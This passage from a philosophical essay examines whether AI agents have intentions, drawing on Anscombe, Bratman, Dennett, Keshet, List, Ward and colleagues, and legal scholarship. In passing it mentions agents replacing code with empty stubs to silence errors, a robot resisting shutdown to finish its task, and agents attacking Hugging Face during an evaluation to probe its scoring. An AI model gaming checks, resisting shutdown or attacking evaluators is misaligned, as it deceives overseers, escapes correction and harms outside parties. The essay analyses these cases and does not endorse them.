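For most of Dung's dimensions, degrees work better than a single yes or no. Knowing that a program can plan for six hours but can't start without an instruction is more informative than knowing that someone has called it an agent. Acting for reasons is different, because the old dispute about mechanism still applies to it. Pippin would deny that any mechanism could consider its reasons as reasons, and a machine's high scores for planning and efficacy would not show that he is wrong. Dung thinks that some current or near-future systems might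 meet the requirements for having beliefs, but that having beliefs isn't enough to make them the system's own reasons.

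## Whether artificial agents have intentions

When the agents that ported Bun replaced functions with empty stubs, they may have been trying to translate the program and doing it badly, or only trying to get rid of the error messages. The difference matters to anyone who has to correct them. But both descriptions assume that the agents had an intention, and a sceptic will say that they had none and that the stubs were just the software's output. Whether the sceptic is right depends partly on what an intention is, and philosophers have given very different accounts of that.

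### Anscombe, Bratman and Dennett

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe held that someone acts intentionally when we can properly ask them "Why are you doing that?" in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Suppose a man is working a pump and tapping his foot. If we ask why he is pumping, he says that he is filling the tank. If we ask why he is tapping his foot, he says that he hadn't noticed. His second answer shows that the question doesn't apply, so he isn't tapping intentionally, although something may well be causing him to tap.

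*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses a student's thesis to illustrate the three forms of intention in Anscombe's account. The student intends to finish the thesis by the end of the year, types in order to finish it, and is working on it intentionally. One form can be present without another. For example, an animal or a machine might have an aim in what it is doing now without intending to do anything months later.

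We can ask "Why?" about a machine and answer on its behalf. In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) attribute intentions to an artificial agent after the fact and explain what it is doing by the situation it is bringing about. Anscombe would have found this incomplete, because she thought that people know what they are doing without watching themselves. She imagined a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man comes home with margarine when his list says butter, he has made a mistake that he can't correct by changing the list, but if the detective's notes say butter, the mistake is in the notes.

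A software agent's plan could be like either document. Suppose the agent writes that it will run the tests before merging the code, but merges without running them. If it then goes back and runs the tests, it is using the plan as the shopper uses his list. If it instead edits the plan to match what it did, the plan is closer to the detective's notes.

Michael Bratman's 1987 account concerns plans directly. A woman may want to spend Saturday at the coast and also want to spend it at home. Once she intends to go to the coast, she has settled the matter. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises what such an intention does, following Bratman and the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who defined intention as "choice with commitment". The intention gives her a problem to solve, so she looks up trains, and it rules out conflicting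 plans, such as lunch with her sister in town. She also keeps track of whether her plan is working, and looks for a bus if the train doesn't come. She need not intend everything she expects to result, such as getting sand in her shoes.

Software agents do something like most of this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary code that repeatedly calls the model, runs the tools it requests and returns the results. An agent translating a file works out the steps, rejects those that don't fit the plan, and tries another way when a test fails. But Bratman was describing people, who already have beliefs and desires for their plans to serve, so a critic can say that the agent has only the structure of an intention.

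Daniel Dennett's account is much easier for a machine to satisfy. When we predict a chess computer's move by asking which move would be a good one, we take what Dennett called the intentional stance. He defined an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from that stance. He thought that having beliefs and desires was nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way, for people as much as for chess programs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) therefore understates his view when it calls the stance a pragmatic strategy that implies nothing about a system's real nature.

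One objection to the intentional stance is that we can too easily apply it to things that have no intentions. Freire and colleagues mention an animated film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which two triangles and a circle move about. Nearly everyone who watches it sees a chase and a fight. The shapes have no intentions, but "the big triangle is chasing the circle" summarises the film far better than a table of their positions would. Dennett can answer that the description fails as soon as we interfere. If we draw a wall across the circle's path, the circle goes straight through it, whereas something that was trying to escape would go round.

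### What sampling has to do with choosing

Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, argued in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (June 2026) that a language model does not commit itself to anything. He bases part of his case on how these models produce text.

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

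probability of a token = e^(its score ÷ T) ÷ (the sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all tokens)

T is the "temperature", a number that the person running the model can set. Suppose an agent is arranging a journey, and the next word could be "train", "coach" or "plane", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add to 11.11, so the probability of "train" is 7.39 ÷ 11.11, or about 0.67. At temperature 0.5, dividing by T doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, which widens the gaps between them.

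| Next word | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| train | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| coach | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| plane | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The program then draws a word at random with these probabilities. At temperature 1, it writes "plane" about once in eleven tries, and at 0.5 about once in sixty. Engineers sometimes restrict the draw to the most likely words. If they allow only the top two at temperature 1, the probability of "train" rises to 0.73 and "plane" can't occur.

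Keshet says that nothing here amounts to choosing. The draw makes the output vary, but an action belongs to someone because she endorses it and can answer for it, and being hard to predict has nothing to do with that. His wider argument is about moral responsibility, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does is morally responsible.
2. To commit itself, an agent needs mental states that mean something to it, and it must be able to take its actions as its own.
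3. Language models have neither.
4. So language models are not morally responsible for anything.

He is surely right about the draw, since it would be absurd if raising the temperature made a system freer. The point also counts against a proposal, discussed by Freire and colleagues, that language models have communicative intentions in a weak sense because they have some freedom within a system of choices. A lottery machine has many possible outputs but doesn't intend to communicate anything.

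But even if sampling isn't choosing, a system that samples might still make choices. An engineer can turn sampling off, so that the program always writes the word with the highest score, here "train". This neither gives the system an intention nor takes one away. Whether it has intentions must depend on how it arrives at the scores and on what it does after the word appears.

On Bratman's account, what happens after a choice is especially important. A random draw is not evidence of commitment, but it doesn't rule commitment out. Suppose the woman can't decide between two beaches and tosses a coin, then books a room near the winning beach and turns down an invitation for the same day. She plainly intends to go there, although chance picked the place. If the agent draws "coach", looks up coach times and rejects a hotel because it is too far from the coach station, it is doing what she does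 after the toss.

Keshet makes a more serious case against the scores. He says that training rewards a model for predicting the next word in human-written text, so the scores reflect regularities in language rather than an understanding of what is true. He argues that the model's words, like a thermometer's reading, have only the derived intentionality that Searle attributed to computers. Keshet extends the argument to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and may produce several solutions before selecting one. He says that a program that selects the most frequent answer has not weighed the alternatives as competing reasons.

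Keshet says that during training the model always continues human text, never its own, but this describes only the first stage. Developers usually train agents further by letting them attempt tasks and making the successful attempts more likely in future. After this reinforcement learning, the scores depend partly on whether the agent's code ran. Keshet can keep his conclusion, because success doesn't have to mean anything to a system it has shaped, but he can't support it by saying that the scores reflect only how people use words.

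### When an explanation needs intentions

The philosopher Christian List draws the opposite conclusion about machines. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he counts a system as having free will if it acts on beliefs and goals, if it has different courses of action open to it, and if its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. He thinks we should credit a system with these capacities if we need them to explain its behaviour.

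This resembles Dennett's view, but List wants intentions to be real, not just an observer's interpretation. He points out that a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but having the licence isn't what makes them able to. In the same way, he treats our need to mention a system's goals to explain what it does as evidence that it has goals. Physicists similarly believe in gravity because assuming it lets them explain so well how things move.

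Some object that an AI system is really just an algorithm. List replies that a person is also just neurons at one level of description. When a person raises her arm in a committee meeting, we explain it by her intention to vote yes. List gives two conditions for that explanation to be right: she wouldn't have raised her arm without the intention, and she would still have raised it with the same intention in similar circumstances. He thinks a machine's goal could meet the same conditions.

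List agrees with Keshet that randomness is irrelevant. He says that even if a program's exact internal state fixes its next step, a description that mentions only its beliefs and goals may leave several steps open, and that this description is the one that matters for choice. Turning off the sampling would therefore make no difference for List either.

He does not attribute free will to a chess computer, because we can describe it as a rule that assigns a move to each position, without mentioning choices, and he thinks this explains its play equally well. But he adds that a system might qualify if it were so complex that nobody could use such a description. This part of his argument looks weak, because it would be strange if a machine acquired intentions just by becoming too complex for us to describe in this way. A language model, for example, is also a rule, which assigns scores to each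 stretch of text, and the rule is merely too large for us to work with.

List can reply that only our evidence depends on what we are able to explain. That is consistent, but it makes the evidence weaker than it first appears. Nobody can predict a hurricane from its molecules either, but we don't attribute goals to it, because we can explain its behavior by air pressure and temperature. So before attributing a goal to an agent, we need to check that no other broad description explains its behavior equally well. For a language model, the obvious alternative is that it continues a text as the people who wrote its training data would have.

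### Answers that change with the wording

Keshet and List both discuss inconsistent answers. Keshet observes that a model may produce the claim that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another. He says that it can't reconcile the two or treat either as authoritative. List considers the objection that such a system has no stable beliefs. Following Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, he answers that keeping track of the truth would help a system predict words, so training might produce something like beliefs as a by-product, and whether it does has to be investigated empirically. He cites a study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models contain representations of places and dates that remained stable when the prompts changed.

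That is some evidence that the model has stable beliefs, but stable beliefs don't show that it has intentions. Its answers about promises are also a poor test of whether it has an aim. A barrister may argue on Monday that a contract is binding and on Tuesday that a very similar one isn't, and on both days she intends to win her client's case. Similarly, if one user asked the model to defend keeping promises and another asked it to help excuse a broken one, the aim of giving people what they ask for would explain both answers.

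Suppose instead that someone tells a travel agent program to book "the train or the coach, whichever is better", and it books the train. She then starts over, asking for "the coach or the train", and it books the coach. No sensible aim explains this. By List's own conditions, we should stop saying that it booked the train because it preferred trains, since that preference should have led to the same booking when only the word order changed. We can explain its behaviour better by saying that it tends to pick whichever option comes first, without referring to any preference about travel.

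People are also sensitive to wording. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of people to choose between the same two responses to an epidemic. 72 per cent chose the certain outcome over a gamble when the responses were described by how many people they would save, but 22 per cent did when they were described by how many would die. We don't conclude that people have no intentions. Keshet might say that a person who sees her two answers side by side will feel that she must give up one of them. A language model that sees both will often reconcile them too, but nothing holds it to that reconciliation in the next conversation unless the harness has kept a record.

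A chatbot that starts afresh each time is a bad candidate for having a commitment in Bratman's sense, whatever text it produces about promises. An agent that keeps its plan on file is a better candidate. We could reword one of the agent's instructions halfway through its work, without changing the instruction's meaning, and see whether the agent keeps to its plan. If it reliably does, List has some evidence that it has an intention. Keshet would presumably answer that even then the plan means nothing to the agent. But if he wouldn't count consistent behaviour as evidence for an intention, he can't treat inconsistent behaviour as strong evidence against one.

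### Guaranteeing the outcome anyway

The examples of the wall in the circle's path and the reworded instruction both involve changing a situation and watching what the agent does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition of intention on this idea. An agent intended an outcome if, had that outcome been guaranteed anyway, some other option would have been at least as good for the agent as the one it chose.

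Imagine a robot that can deliver a parcel by one of two routes. Going down a hallway takes 3 units of effort, but the robot recharges on the way, which is worth 5. Its movement in the hallway also switches on a light, which is worth nothing to it. The direct route takes 1 unit of effort and has no charger. The robot takes the hallway because that route is worth 5 − 3 = 2, while the direct route is worth −1. To find out what the robot intended, we suppose that each outcome in turn is guaranteed on either route, and calculate what the direct route would then be worth.

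| What we guarantee | Value of the hallway | Value of the direct route | Does the robot switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | −1 | No |
| The charge | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| The light | 2 | −1 | No |

A robot goes down a hallway, where it recharges, and a light comes on as a result. If the robot were guaranteed to be charged anyway, it would have no reason to go, so it was going there to recharge. If the light were guaranteed to come on anyway, the robot would still have the same reason to go, so the light was a side effect, even if the robot knew that it would come on.

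The simple version fails when an agent has several reasons for its choice. Suppose the hallway also lets the robot collect a second parcel, worth another 5, so that the hallway is now worth 7. Guaranteeing the charge alone raises the direct route only to 4, so the robot doesn't switch. Guaranteeing the second parcel alone doesn't make it switch either. Guaranteeing both raises the direct route to 9, and the robot switches. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make another option as good, and count everything in that set as intended. The light isn't in the set because guaranteeing the charge and the second parcel is enough.

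The definition covers means as well as ends. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee and resists anyone who tries to switch it off before it has done so. If the robot were guaranteed to stay on, it would not need to resist, so by the definition it intends to stay on, though only in order to fetch the coffee. Researchers who worry about powerful AI agents call such aims instrumental goals.

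All this requires knowing what the outcomes are worth to the agent and what it believes. When this is unknown, Ward and colleagues use a behavioural version, in which the only test is whether the agent would act differently if we fixed the outcome. They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One program had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program carried on to the right-hand end, so it had not been trying to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did stop for the coin, so it had been trying to get it.

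Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked about taking aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for help first. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 answered his question. They infer that it had intended to get him an ambulance. In a game where GPT-4 had to make a user say "banana", it stopped giving hints once the user had said the word, but kept giving them if the user said "apple" instead.

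Sumner could have used the same test to learn something about his stubs, by giving a few agents a compiler that never reported an error. If they had declared the work finished and stopped, they would have been working only to get rid of the error messages, whereas continuing to translate would have shown a further aim. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made a similar kind of claim about agents' aims in August 2026. It reported that when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, they had apparently been trying mainly to understand how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

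### What the test leaves out

Under the behavioural version, almost everything counts as having intentions. A thermostat that turns the heating on intends to warm the room by this test, because it would have left the heating off if something else had guaranteed that the room would be at 20 degrees. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition is very broad, and say that it is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent that maximises something. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always does what is best for it and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so, conditions that real language models don't meet.

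In one of their own examples, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When he added that he already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it stopped once he claimed to know. It is far more likely that the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about. Telling a language model that an outcome has already happened also changes the text it is responding to, and the model may respond to that change rather than to the information about the outcome. This weakens the ambulance example too, because people would naturally write a different reply once help was on the way.

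The test also has to start from a decision. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. They say that Louis didn't intend this death because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. But Davidson's nervous climber knew who was on the rope when his hands slipped. To get that case right, they would have to say that the slip was not a decision, and the test can be applied only if we can already tell decisions from slips.

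The test is designed for one decision at a time, so it does not cover how an intention carries over from one decision to the next, which Bratman thought most important. It also does not cover an intention to do something next year that the agent has not yet begun to carry out. A robot could pass the test and forget about its battery a moment later. Keshet could add that anyone who relies on the numbers is assuming what he denies. An engineer can set the value of a charge at 5, but it doesn't follow that the charge matters to the robot.

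The test is designed to exclude harm that an agent foresees but doesn't want. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car, he didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would have lit the fire even if something else had been certain to wreck the car. Lawyers sometimes count a nearly certain side effect as intended, which they call indirect intent.

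### Intention in law

Lawyers have other reasons not to wait for philosophers to agree. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), argue that legal intent has never been simply a report of what went on in someone's mind. In a 1954 Virginia case they cite, a man claimed he had signed away his farm as a joke, but the court enforced the sale because his words and behaviour would have led a reasonable person to take him seriously. Courts also convict companies of crimes that require intent, although companies don't have minds.

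Gervais and Nay therefore ask when a court should *treat* an AI system's conduct as intentional, and suggest five factors:

- how far the system starts things and chooses its own means without a person controlling it at the time;
- whether it keeps pursuing an objective and adapts when something gets in the way;
- whether its design leads people to trust or rely on it;
- how hard it is for anyone, including its makers, to explain what it did;
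- where people use it, with a lower threshold in fields such as healthcare or where the users are children.

On the second factor, they report their own experiment, in which agents faced repeated failures. In fifty trials, no agent drifted from its objective, even when it gave up trying to achieve it. Bratman would look for this persistence, which, together with the first factor, overlaps with what Dung calls goal-directedness and autonomy. List would also count this sort of behaviour as evidence.

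The other three factors have little to do with whether the system intends anything. A chatbot doesn't come closer to having an intention because a lonely teenager is using it. Gervais and Nay would agree, since they say their factors justify attributing intent for a legal purpose and do not establish that it exists. The same conduct might count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial. In either case, they would leave responsibility with the people who built, deployed or used the machine rather than with the machine itself, much as a dog's owner has to pay when the dog bites someone.

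The gap between the legal question and the philosophical one is clearest in the factor of opacity. Gervais and Nay include it because a victim can hardly prove what a developer intended if nobody can reconstruct what the system did, and a company shouldn't benefit from that. This is a sensible rule about the burden of proof. But if engineers learned to read an agent's plans directly and found that it had been following one, there would be better evidence that it had an intention and, on this factor, a weaker case for treating its conduct as intentional in law.
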